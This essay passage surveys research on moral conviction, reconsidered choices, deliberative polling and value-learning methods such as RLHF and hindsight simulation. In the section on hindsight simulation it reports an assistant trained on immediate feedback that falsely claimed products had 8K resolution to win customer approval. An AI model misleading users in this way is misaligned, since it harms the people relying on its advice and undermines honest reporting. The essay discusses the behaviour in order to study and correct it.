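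Later work has mostly supported the link between conviction and intolerance. Skitka and colleagues report the link in China as well as the United States. Garrett and Bankert (2018), in *The Moral Roots of Partisan Division*, used two national samples and found that people who tend to moralise politics are more hostile to the other party, however strongly they support their own. One team found no relationship between conviction and prejudice, but it did not account for whether the targets agreed with the participants. Skitka's group reasonably objects that conviction should make people avoid only those who disagree with them.

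### Treating an attitude as a fact

Morgan and Skitka (2020) asked people how far they regarded their positions on various issues as objectively true, and how far they thought those positions applied to everyone, in every time and culture. When data on 21 issues from three studies were combined, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with perceived objectivity and at 0.44 with perceived universality. Skitka and colleagues add that conviction predicted both ratings even when the researchers controlled for measures of attitude strength.

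These are large correlations for survey research, but conviction still accounts for only about 25% of the variation in perceived objectivity and 19% of the variation in perceived universality (the squares of the correlations). Many people must therefore have convictions that they don't regard as facts, or regard their views as facts without much moral conviction.

Other research also finds that people treat moral claims more like facts than like tastes. Participants in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* rated ethical statements as almost as objective as statements about the physical world, and much more objective than statements of taste. But their ratings also depended on how strong their moral opinions were and how much they thought people disagreed.

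Such ratings may measure more than what people think about truth. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2024), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, point out that the ratings vary widely from one moral issue to another and respond to social influences. They also provide evidence that people treat these judgements as signals of how tolerant someone is. Participants saw relativists, who think moral claims are true only relative to a point of view, as more tolerant and empathic. Someone who says it is objectively true that torture is wrong may therefore partly mean that she won't tolerate people who defend it. The correlation between the ratings and conviction would then partly reflect intolerance, which conviction already predicts.

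In *Should morality be abolished?*, Wright and Pölzler found that people were less tolerant of disagreement about moral issues they regarded as objectively grounded. Moral conviction and the belief that most other people agreed with them statistically mediated this link. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* cites evidence that perceived agreement causes people to see a moral view as more objective, which complicates the claim that convictions don't depend on peers. A person might keep her opinion when her friends reject it but become less sure that it is objectively true.

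### Courts, majorities and bargains

*Moral and religious convictions* describes the independence of moral convictions from authorities and peers as the most robustly replicated finding of Skitka's research programme. In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide. The best predictor of whether people accepted the ruling as fair was the strength of their moral conviction about assisted suicide, not how legitimate they had thought the Court was beforehand. Opponents with strong convictions thought the decision was unfair and non-binding even if they had previously respected the Court. The researchers later found the same pattern after the Court's decision on same-sex marriage.

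In one experiment, people read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision went against their moral convictions. In another, people read that a defendant had been either killed by a vigilante or executed after a fair trial. Those with strong moral convictions about his guilt or innocence judged his death equally fair or unfair in both cases. The procedure affected people's judgments only when his guilt was unclear.

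Football fans also judge referees by whether a decision favours their team, so these reactions may not be specific to morality. A better comparison comes from research on conformity, where people with strong moral convictions kept their views when they learned that most people disagreed, even after researchers controlled for several measures of attitude strength.

Moral convictions also make people less willing to bargain. People who moralise a political issue dislike proposed compromises on it and give less support to politicians who would negotiate. In economic games adapted to represent political compromises, players with moral convictions took more aggressive positions against opponents they thought disagreed with them. These results fit the psychological side of Enoch's argument about standing one's ground, but they don't show that anyone is entitled to do so.

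### The same question two months later

If people see their convictions as facts, their convictions should also change less over time. Researchers asked 607 students at Ohio State University what they thought of alcohol and how far their opinion reflected their moral beliefs. About two months later, 454 of them gave their opinion of alcohol again. Each extra point in the first attitude score predicted 0.83 extra points in the second among students who saw their opinion as relatively closely tied to their moral beliefs, and 0.67 among those who saw it as less so.

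The difference became smaller and could have been due to chance once the researchers controlled for certainty, importance, mixed feelings, and two other features of the students' attitudes. They ran four more studies, bringing the total to 19 topics, with gaps between surveys as short as two days. Moral attitudes were more stable in those four studies even after similar controls, though the size of the effect varied by topic.

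Certainty also predicted stability in the same four studies, independently of morality, so conviction was not unusual in predicting it. In two of the studies, with the other features held constant, people unexpectedly changed their opinions more on topics they considered important. This is hard to explain if conviction, certainty and importance all measure a single underlying strength.

### One more dimension of strength

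Many researchers see no need to distinguish moral attitudes from other strong attitudes. *Attitude Strength* describes moral basis as perhaps the most studied new dimension of strength since 1995, and lists it alongside dimensions such as importance, certainty and knowledge. *Hypocrisy judgements are affected by target attitude strength and attitude* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2023) likewise refers to research on "moral attitudes as strong attitudes".

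Experiments on persuasion give this view some support. People generally resist arguments against their strong attitudes, but they can be more open to an argument that matches the source of that strength. An emotional message works better on attitudes that rest on emotion, and a message about confidence works better on people who feel confident. In one experiment on recycling and other topics, people whose attitudes rested more on morality were less moved by a practical argument and more moved by a moral one. Moral attitudes therefore seem to follow a pattern also found in other strong attitudes.

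The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's profile *Linda Skitka* describes her work as being about how moral attitudes differ "in consequence and kind" from strong non-moral ones. Yet Skitka and colleagues argue that morality is a matter of degree "rather than strictly a matter of kind". Attitudes to smoking, for example, have become steadily more moralised over the past 50 or 60 years. The researchers also think that measuring the strength of a conviction explains more than simply dividing attitudes into moral and non-moral.

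These descriptions are compatible. A sound varies in both pitch and loudness, and making it louder doesn't raise its pitch. Moral conviction might similarly vary by degree but be separate from extremity or importance. The other side can accept this, because *Attitude Strength* also treats the dimensions as distinct and finds no agreed way of grouping them. Both sides can therefore say that conviction isn't just a high score on some other measure, without claiming that a preference becomes a different kind of mental state at some point on the scale.

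Physical evidence might reveal a sharper difference between moral conviction and attitude strength. *Fired Up by Morality* reports a laboratory experiment on whether conviction is simply another kind of strength or comes from a distinctive way of processing information. The experiment measured bodily arousal as well as what people reported. According to Skitka and colleagues' summary, people with stronger convictions had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, after controls for attitude importance and extremity. This makes it less likely that conviction is only a way of talking. But films and sport also cause arousal, so the result doesn't identify a specifically moral state.

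### What the controls can miss

Most of these findings depend on controlling for attitude strength, which is difficult because questionnaires measure it imperfectly. Suppose that morality has no separate effect, and that a single underlying strength correlates at 0.4 with how far people want to stay from their opponents. Suppose also that one question about moral conviction and one about importance each measure this strength with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in the answers reflects real differences in strength and the rest is noise.

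The answers to each question then have a correlation of about 0.36 with distance and 0.8 with each other. A researcher who controls for importance will calculate the effect of conviction, in standard units, as

0.36 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.20

The true effect is zero. Conviction appears to matter because the question about importance leaves out some of the underlying strength, and the question about conviction partly measures what is left out. Surveying more people would only make the false effect look more certain. Controlling for three equally reliable measures instead of one would reduce the false effect to about 0.11, which a large survey could still easily detect.

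The reliability in this example is realistic. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, from 2025, measures conviction with two questions and reports reliabilities of 0.83 to 0.87 for three political issues. It measures importance and certainty separately. One certainty question asks how sure people are that they are correct, which is close to asking whether they think there is a correct answer. Controlling for certainty could therefore also remove part of what makes a conviction distinctive, and make the effect of conviction look too small.

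Noise can't explain everything, though. If conviction and importance were both noisy measures of one underlying strength, they should predict behaviour in the same direction. Skitka and colleagues report that measures of strength sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite direction from conviction, as importance did in two of the studies of stability. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence against a single underlying strength, but much weaker evidence that moral conviction is unlike every other dimension.

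Most studies of moral conviction are correlational. Conviction might make people angry at their opponents, or anger might lead them to see an issue as moral. Studies that followed people over time found effects in both directions. When researchers led participants to think that one of their attitudes rested on morality, the participants resisted persuasion more, but did not necessarily become more certain of the attitude or consider it more important.

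This is better evidence that a sense of morality has an effect of its own. But it also suggests that the effect can come from how people describe an attitude to themselves, and that an experimenter can supply the description. Felt certainty can be just as superficial. *Attitude Strength* describes an experiment in which students read a message and took a quiz that researchers had made either very easy or very difficult. The researchers told those who did well that they must have thought hard about the message. These students became more certain of their attitudes and more willing to act on them, although they hadn't thought any harder than the others.

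### Convictions that rest on mistakes

Suppose a man refuses to buy a brand of coffee because he believes the company uses child labour. He would rather go without coffee than drink it, he thinks everyone should boycott it, and he keeps away from colleagues who don't. But he has confused the company with another that has a similar name. If he knew this, he would buy the coffee, because it is cheap and he likes it.

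Moral conviction and informed preference vary independently, as strength and informed preference do.

| | Further facts would reverse it | Further facts would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Boycotting the wrong coffee company | Boycotting the company that does use child labour |
| **No moral conviction** | Mildly preferring the biscuit that contains nuts | Mildly preferring tea to coffee |

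The boycotter would score high on every measure in these surveys and the tea drinker would score low, even though only the tea drinker's preference is informed. The standard questions about moral conviction don't measure whether people are right about the relevant facts, so they can't distinguish the two boycotts. Stability doesn't distinguish them either, since the boycotter could give the same answer two months later simply because nobody had corrected him.

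People can resist authority and still respond to facts. Someone who rejected the Supreme Court's ruling on assisted suicide had learned what the Court decided about the powers of the states, but nothing new about dying patients. She could consistently reject the ruling and still change her mind about assisted suicide after reading about those patients' experiences. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* also describes convictions as resistant to cost-benefit analysis. That is more worrying if it means that people refuse to find out about the costs, but they may already know the costs and think they don't matter.

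Information can also create convictions. Skitka and colleagues describe how someone who has always thought that killing is wrong may learn something that leads her to connect this belief with eating meat. Her new conviction might be closer to her informed preference than her old taste for meat was. The boycotter also formed his conviction after learning something true, that a company uses child labour, but he wrongly believed that the coffee he was refusing to buy came from that company.

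## Studies in which people are informed or reconsider

We could find out whether the man boycotting the wrong coffee would change his mind by telling him about the mix-up and asking him again. Some researchers have done something similar on a larger scale, improving people's information or reasoning and then measuring their preferences again. No study has made anyone fully informed, so the results are only a rough guide to idealised preferences, but one study gives some evidence on whether strong preferences are more resistant to change than weak ones.

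### Showing people their own inconsistencies

The American statistician Leonard Savage once reversed a preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He accepted that preferences are subjective and so can't be wrong in the ordinary way, but he thought that in "a different, more subtle sense they can be". In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) designed a laboratory experiment to detect such errors.

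The main results come from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who began by considering six rules of consistent choice. One rule is that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should still pick A over B when C is unavailable. Participants saw each rule illustrated with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. This decision could affect their pay. On average, about 85% let the rule choose.

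They then chose among gambles that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Suppose black offers a 20% chance of $10, grey a 40% chance of $6, and white a 20% chance of $7. Someone might pick black from all three but grey when white is missing, even though white is plainly worse than black and seems irrelevant to how black compares with grey. Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

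Finally, the participants saw each rule they had selected next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. In 468 such conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time and dropped the rule only 13% of the time. They revised most often, in 79% of cases, when they had given two different answers to the same question. They changed their choices in only 34% of conflicts with the independence rule, which holds that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which of the two you prefer.

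The participants left 37% of all conflicts unresolved, but this doesn't mean they were firmly attached to both the rule and the choice. In another version of the experiment, which produced more conflicts per person, people left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last, probably because many had grown tired of the task.

People who change an answer after an experimenter points to a rule may only be complying. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck used neutral wording and also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A if you prefer A to B and B to C. Only about 11% of people selected an opposite rule. When these people's choices conflicted with the opposite rule they had selected, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices in 20%. This suggests that people weren't just obeying any rule they were shown.

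This check worked less well online, where Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version with 500 people that tested only the independence rule. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24%. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants were less attentive, which is plausible. A bigger problem is that people with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning tended to change their choices to fit the independence rule, while those with above-average scores were about as likely to drop the rule. If revising brought people closer to what they would want after reasoning well, the better reasoners should have favoured the rule at least as much as the others.

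In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same underlying choices in seven formats. A student might see an investment as a gamble in two stages and later as a single gamble with the same overall odds. If her choices differed, the researchers showed her both together and, without stating any rule, asked whether the situations were different enough for that to make sense. She could keep both choices, change one or swap them. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole exercise.

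The returning students resolved 46% of the inconsistencies they saw. They were also asked to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed, and changed only 1.9% of these. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. Circular preferences, such as liking A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

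People clearly don't change their answers at random when asked to reconsider. But the comparison can't rule out that students revised their choices to look consistent, because those whose choices already agreed had no inconsistency to remove. Benjamin and colleagues also have doubts about their wording, which may have suggested a mistake by telling students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. Options also kept the same letters across formats, a hint that the answers should match.

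One kind of inconsistency persisted. Students sometimes took a different risk after turning down a safe investment than they did when the safe investment had never been offered. They did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. If they were only complying, it is hard to see why they complied everywhere else and not here. Some may really care about the safe investment they gave up.

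### Fewer slips or new wants

The revised choices leaned slightly towards the riskier investments. The abstract of *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin 2022) reports that the students became less averse to risk, but the full paper of the same title finds no clear change in their average attitude to risk. It uses a model that separates this attitude from random error in their choices, and finds that the variance of the error fell by about 70%.

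The Bradley–Terry rule shows how both findings could be true. Suppose a student prefers the riskier investment with a strength of 1. If her consistency is 0.5, she picks it 62% of the time, and if reconsidering raises her consistency to 1.5, she picks it 82% of the time. She seems more willing to take risks only because she makes fewer errors. The model assumes that departures from a standard theory of choice are errors. If it is right, the revised choices mostly give a clearer view of preferences the students already had.

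The students' own explanations only partly fit this picture. They said that 46% of their revisions corrected a mistake in their first choice, and that another 38% came about because answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for consistency. An actualist can easily accept that people correct mistakes, but Enoch's question arises again if an hour of questions gave a student a new desire.

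Neither experiment measured how strongly people held their original preferences, so we can't tell whether strong ones were more likely to survive. The experiments offer only hints, which conflict. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants remarked that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, which suggests that people revised their weak preferences. But the Cornell students said that some options were equally good in 25% of the cases where they left an inconsistency alone, and in only 9% of the cases where they revised. Someone who doesn't care which option she gets has little reason to change her answer.

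### The inner rational agent

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to the idea that removing errors reveals a person's true preferences. They argued that economists who think this way picture a rational agent with stable preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. But psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent, and people might reason without error and still want different things in different settings.

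A woman might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. If an experimenter shows her both choices and she settles on fruit, the objector will say that the experimenter has only put her in a third setting.

A 1988 experiment by Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Amos Tversky gives this some support. They described a risky option in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. Benjamin and colleagues report that the share of people choosing the risky option after seeing both descriptions fell between the shares for each description alone. McNeil and her co-authors concluded that if someone's decisions change with the description, we can't tell from those decisions what that person really prefers.

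Which reasons people hear also matters. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants liked the rules partly because a simple rule is appealing when nobody mentions the reasons for breaking it. When Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the independence rule in 1974, people found the arguments against it more compelling. The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment can't make up for leaving out such arguments, since hardly anyone would have a good reason to follow those rules.

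The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can talk about purified preferences without believing in a hidden agent. In a passage that Benjamin and colleagues quote, he describes such preferences as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute, of what matters most". On this view, the woman's choice of fruit deserves weight because she affirms it, even if she had no settled preference for fruit beforehand.

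Hausman's reply is good, and it removes any need for a second kind of mental state. But it relies entirely on endorsement, which exposes it to Watson's challenge to Frankfurt. A critic can ask why what a participant affirms in front of an experimenter should outrank what she took from the counter.

Some evidence suggests that the Cornell students were doing more than making their choices consistent. Among those who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5% of initial choices matched across the sessions, compared with 77.7% of revised choices. The word "but" could have pushed them to be consistent, but it couldn't have steered them towards a particular option, let alone the same one weeks later. Still, the improvement is small, and more than a fifth of the revised choices did not match.

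### A weekend in Dallas

The students already knew the odds of every gamble, so these experiments mostly improved their reasoning. A deliberative poll tries to improve participants' information as well. A random sample of the public answers a set of questions, reads a balanced briefing, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the original questions again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the questions at about the same times but had no briefing or organised discussion.

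Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers focused on 26 that sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. The table gives average ratings for six of them, with separate figures for participants whose first rating was 10.

| Proposal | Party | All members, before and after | Members who started at 10, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 7.05, 4.72 | 6.49 |
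| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 7.90, 5.32 | 6.62 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 7.52, 5.72 | 7.35 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | Democrats | 6.82, 3.51 | 4.56 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 8.31, 6.34 | 7.21 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | Democrats | 8.90, 9.06 | 9.61 |

Republicans became much more sympathetic to immigrants, and Democrats became less supportive of several expensive proposals, partly because they worried about the national debt. Some opinions hardly moved, such as Democrats' support for the Paris agreement. The control group's opinions changed very little. On 20 of the 26 proposals, the parties converged significantly more than they did in the control group.

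Fishkin and colleagues took precautions against social pressure. Participants gave their final answers in confidence, the groups never voted, and moderators were told to hide their own views. But each participant spent the weekend with the same dozen or so people, and probably came to like some of them. Fishkin and colleagues also mention earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

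That finding is a problem for the view that facts alone turn actual preferences into idealised ones. Brandt might say that people need to confront facts repeatedly and vividly, and that a conversation with a neighbour who can't afford insurance does this better than a booklet. A sceptic might say that the neighbour's presence changed their minds, rather than the facts. The Dallas poll can't show which explanation is right, because every participant received the briefing and took part in the discussion.

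People who started at either end of the scale often moved further than other members of their party. Before the weekend, 48% of Republicans gave repeal of the Affordable Care Act a 10, and their average then fell by about 2.7 points. We can calculate from the figures for the whole party that the other Republicans' average fell by only about 1 point. But those who began at 10 still favoured repeal on average, while the others moved from slight support (about 5.2) to slight opposition (about 4.2).

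The same thing happened across the 26 proposals. For each proposal, one group in each of the two parties started at the end of the scale their party favoured, which makes 52 groups. After the weekend, the average had crossed the midpoint in only two of these groups (Democrats on savings bonds and Republicans on rejoining a Pacific trade agreement). The average for a whole party crossed it in nine of 52 cases. So strong opinions weakened, but they were less likely to change direction.

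The raw figures probably exaggerate the movement. Someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down, so careless answers alone would lower the group's average the second time. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because Fishkin and colleagues compared these participants with the control group and found a significant effect on all 26 proposals. An average of 7.35 could also come from many people who stayed at 10 and a few who dropped to 0.

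Fishkin and colleagues also point out that the ratings measure how extreme an opinion is, not how strongly people hold it. The published results do not separate opinions people held with certainty, or as moral convictions, from answers they merely ticked.

### Ten months later

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. By July 2020, ten months after the weekend, the participants' scores had moved a long way back toward where they started, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group.

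In October 2020, however, the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The difference was mostly among people whose policy scores had originally been near the middle or slightly to the left of it. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics. Ten months later, participants were more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress, and they followed the campaign more closely.

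If the participants had forgotten what they learned in Dallas, their opinions at the end of the weekend would still be the better guide to their idealised preferences. Similarly, if the thirsty drinker forgets what the label said and reaches for the bleach again, her informed preference is still to leave it alone. The policy scores therefore don't show that the informed opinions were never real.

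However, they had also lived through ten months of news and campaigning, and gone back to their usual friends. Some of what they heard was new and true, and some was one-sided. The scores don't show whether they had lost good information, gained more of it, or stopped being influenced by their group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a government consulting the public needs only the opinions people hold while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a consultation, but someone who wants to define a person's good by her informed preferences also has to say which of her better-informed moments should count, much as Sobel asked which of Susan's ages should count.

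### Estimating enlightened preferences

Estimating what voters would think if they were better informed would be much cheaper than informing them. The American political scientists Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus have both used surveys to do this, and researchers call the results "enlightened preferences". They treat well-informed people as a guide to what less-informed people of the same background would want if they knew more.

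The researcher needs a survey that records people's opinions, their backgrounds, and how much they know about politics. A statistical model then estimates how knowledge and opinion go together within each background. Knowledge is allowed to have different effects on different groups. If k is a person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple version is

P(support) = L + k(H − L)

Here L is the chance that the least-informed people with her background support a policy, and H is the chance that the best-informed do. To find her enlightened preference, the researcher leaves her background unchanged and sets k to 1. Averaging the results over everybody gives the public's enlightened opinion.

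Suppose half of a town's voters rent their homes and half own them, and the council proposes a property tax to pay for cheap housing.

| | Least informed | Best informed | Average knowledge | Predicted support now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Renters** | 40% | 70% | 0.2 | 46% |
| **Owners** | 50% | 30% | 0.6 | 38% |

Support for the tax now stands at 42%. Enlightened support is 50%, the average of 30% among informed homeowners and 70% among other informed voters. If three-quarters of the best-informed voters own their homes, a poll of only those voters would show 40% support. Calculating enlightened support corrects for the fact that well-informed people often have different interests from everybody else.

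Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that being fully informed would have changed a voter's chance of supporting a candidate by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but not all. Presidents running for re-election did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters. Althaus used a similar calculation for opinions on policy.

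"Fully informed" here means only as well informed as the people at the top of the survey's scale. A more basic problem is that a renter who follows local politics closely may do so because she already cares about housing. If caring explains both her knowledge and her support for the tax, giving the same knowledge to an indifferent renter might not change his mind. The model can adjust for differences the survey recorded, such as age and income, but not for ones it missed. A deliberative poll has an advantage here because it measures the same people before and after they learn something.

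The method also produces a probability, whereas idealisers want to know what a particular person would prefer. If it gives a renter a 70% chance of supporting the tax, we still don't know whether he would support it. If informed people with Ines's background split evenly between teaching and engineering, it would give her a 50% chance of preferring each. That figure would be the same whether each of those people already had a settled preference to discover or could have gone either way depending on what they heard first.

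The standard calculation also does not show whether strong preferences would change less than weak ones, because it relies on a single survey in which nobody learns anything. Repeating it separately for people with strong and weak opinions would give results that are hard to interpret, because learning about politics may itself strengthen people's opinions. The group with strong opinions could therefore include many people who feel strongly because they are already well informed. A better test would be to estimate enlightened preferences before a deliberative poll, record how strongly each participant holds her opinion, and then see who moves towards the estimate.

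## Value-learning methods that ask for informed or reflective preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two outputs and picks one, and developers train a reward model on many such choices. People make these choices without the briefing and the weekend to think that participants in a deliberative poll get before organisers count their opinions.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that a comparison between two answers doesn't record why someone preferred one, whether their reasons were good, or how strong the preference was. People also can't say that they would like one answer for themselves but think the other is better for the public, or ask for something that neither answer offers. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, it asked annotators to consider how helpful, honest and harmless each answer was, and then reduced their feedback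 to a single score.

The same study examined what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Of these, 49% asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. But some meant that the AI should cite sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People also often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers can't express. These were quick survey answers, so they are no closer to being fully informed than the comparisons are. Researchers have tried both letting people express their preferences in more detail and giving them more information, which are separate improvements.

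### Judging advice by its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that the value of advice depends on what happens when somebody acts on it. An evaluator who judges a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess what will happen, and the assistant can influence that guess. Training on such judgements therefore rewards the assistant for making people too optimistic. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, gives evaluators more information by showing them a simulated outcome before they judge the conversation.

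Their main test was an imaginary shop. The assistant could see the prices and eight features of three products, such as televisions. A larger language model played a customer who had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about it. The customer then decided whether to buy and compared the service with another assistant's. In the ordinary condition, the customer made this comparison immediately. In the hindsight condition, the larger model first simulated what happened next, including whether the product met the requirement. Each condition supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

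Liang and colleagues scored the results by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scored 0.8.

With immediate feedback, one small assistant had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. At least 71% of its customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. In one conversation it falsely told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18, and the assistant correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

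These ratings came from a simulated customer, so the experiment with real people matters more. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants, gave each a requirement, and assigned half to an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. Participants chose what to ask about, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

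| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before learning the outcome** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after learning the outcome** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **Average utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate (from returns)** | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary feedback can fail. Customers liked the two assistants about equally until they knew what they had bought, so a developer could not have used their immediate approval to decide which one to release. Asking how strongly they approved wouldn't have helped either, since both sets of customers were fairly pleased.

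This is in effect the test of correcting a false belief, and one of the clearest examples with real people. Ratings of the first assistant fell by more than a point once people learned the facts, while ratings of the second hardly changed. The study also offers some indirect evidence that informed approval can be forecast. Simulated customers supplied all the training feedback, yet real customers who had learned the facts rated the hindsight-trained assistant higher, so the simulation must have predicted well enough what informed people would approve of.

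However, the researchers told participants what to want. A participant told to find an 8K television wanted one both before and after learning that she had bought a different kind. An actualist can therefore explain every number in the table without mentioning idealised preferences. The experiment supports giving people facts about means, which almost nobody disputes, but it couldn't have detected a change in what anyone wanted for its own sake.

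The outcomes used in training needn't be perfectly accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading anyone about the future. When they used the small assistant's own model to simulate outcomes, utility was still positive, at 0.12. Their argument is a good reason to expect less flattery, but it doesn't guarantee good advice. If the simulation wrongly predicted that everyone would love 8K, the assistant would learn to recommend it honestly to people who couldn't see the difference.

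### How far ahead an evaluator has to look

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback from someone who sees enough of the consequences approaches the feedback of someone who sees all of them. Their evaluator chooses between two outcomes by the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to D, the true difference in total reward between them. For someone who sees only N further steps, D can be wrong by at most

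e = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step, and γ < 1 is the weight of a reward relative to the same reward one step earlier. The proof adds up how much the steps the evaluator hasn't seen could change the comparison. Each could change it by at most r_max − r_min, and each step counts only γ times as much as the one before, so the total is finite and shrinks as N grows.

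Suppose the evaluator's consistency, β, is 1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and D is 1. An evaluator who saw everything would pick the better outcome 73% of the time.

| Further steps shown | Largest possible error in D | Chance of picking the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | Anywhere from 0.03% to over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 48% to 89% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

The theorem guarantees practically nothing when none of the consequences are shown, and showing 50 steps is almost as good as showing all of them. But the number of steps needed depends heavily on how much the future counts. If γ were 0.99, reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 750 steps. For someone deciding whether to have children, most of what matters may lie far beyond what a simulation can reliably show.

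The theorem also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. It represents what she cares about as a single quantity that doesn't vary with time. Seeing more of the future teaches her more about how much reward each option brings, but never changes what counts as a reward. This assumption fits the case of televisions but not that of Ines, whose preference depends on which career she hears about first. There would be no fixed answer for her feedback to approach.

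Someone who thinks an idealised preference is only another preference can accept the proof and question this assumption. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that one evaluator's feedback comes close to another's. The argument starts from the premise that the all-seeing evaluator's feedback is the right target.

### Helping people work out what they think

The other approach is to help people reflect before a machine learns from them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, doubt that people have ready-made preferences about unfamiliar questions. In their system, a person sees varied examples of an agent's behaviour and says what is good or bad about each. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The person explains which of these matter and revises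 their earlier answers if their view has changed. Finally, the system asks about the example it is least sure of. A language model given the whole conversation then serves as that person's reward model.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent was behaving respectfully while it collected apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with an owner. After talking to the system for about 16 minutes, they labelled 50 more examples. Their personal reward models predicted these labels with 68% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A comparison system that used people's explanations of the examples but not the reflective dialogue reached 59%.

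In the second study, nine people decided whom a driverless car should endanger in a series of dilemmas. The reflective system was 65% accurate and the comparison system 53%. With so few people, the true advantage could plausibly be from 4 to 27 points. Simple neural networks trained on 30 of a person's labels reached 79%, although the reflective system was given only six examples.

The conversations helped a machine predict people's judgements from very little data, but it is less clear that they brought those judgements closer to what people would think under ideal conditions. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back to revise their answers. Most of the benefit may have come from people explaining views they already had, and Blair and colleagues note that the method helped even people with fixed opinions.

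Several participants told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. One might have cared at first only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, then also about whether it picked up garbage. This change could come from reflection or from the power of suggestion. To find out which, researchers would have to run the test that compares information with empty persuasion, for instance by suggesting a feature unrelated to respect, such as whether the agent moves in a straight line. If people adopted that feature as readily, the dialogue would be supplying preferences instead of drawing them out.

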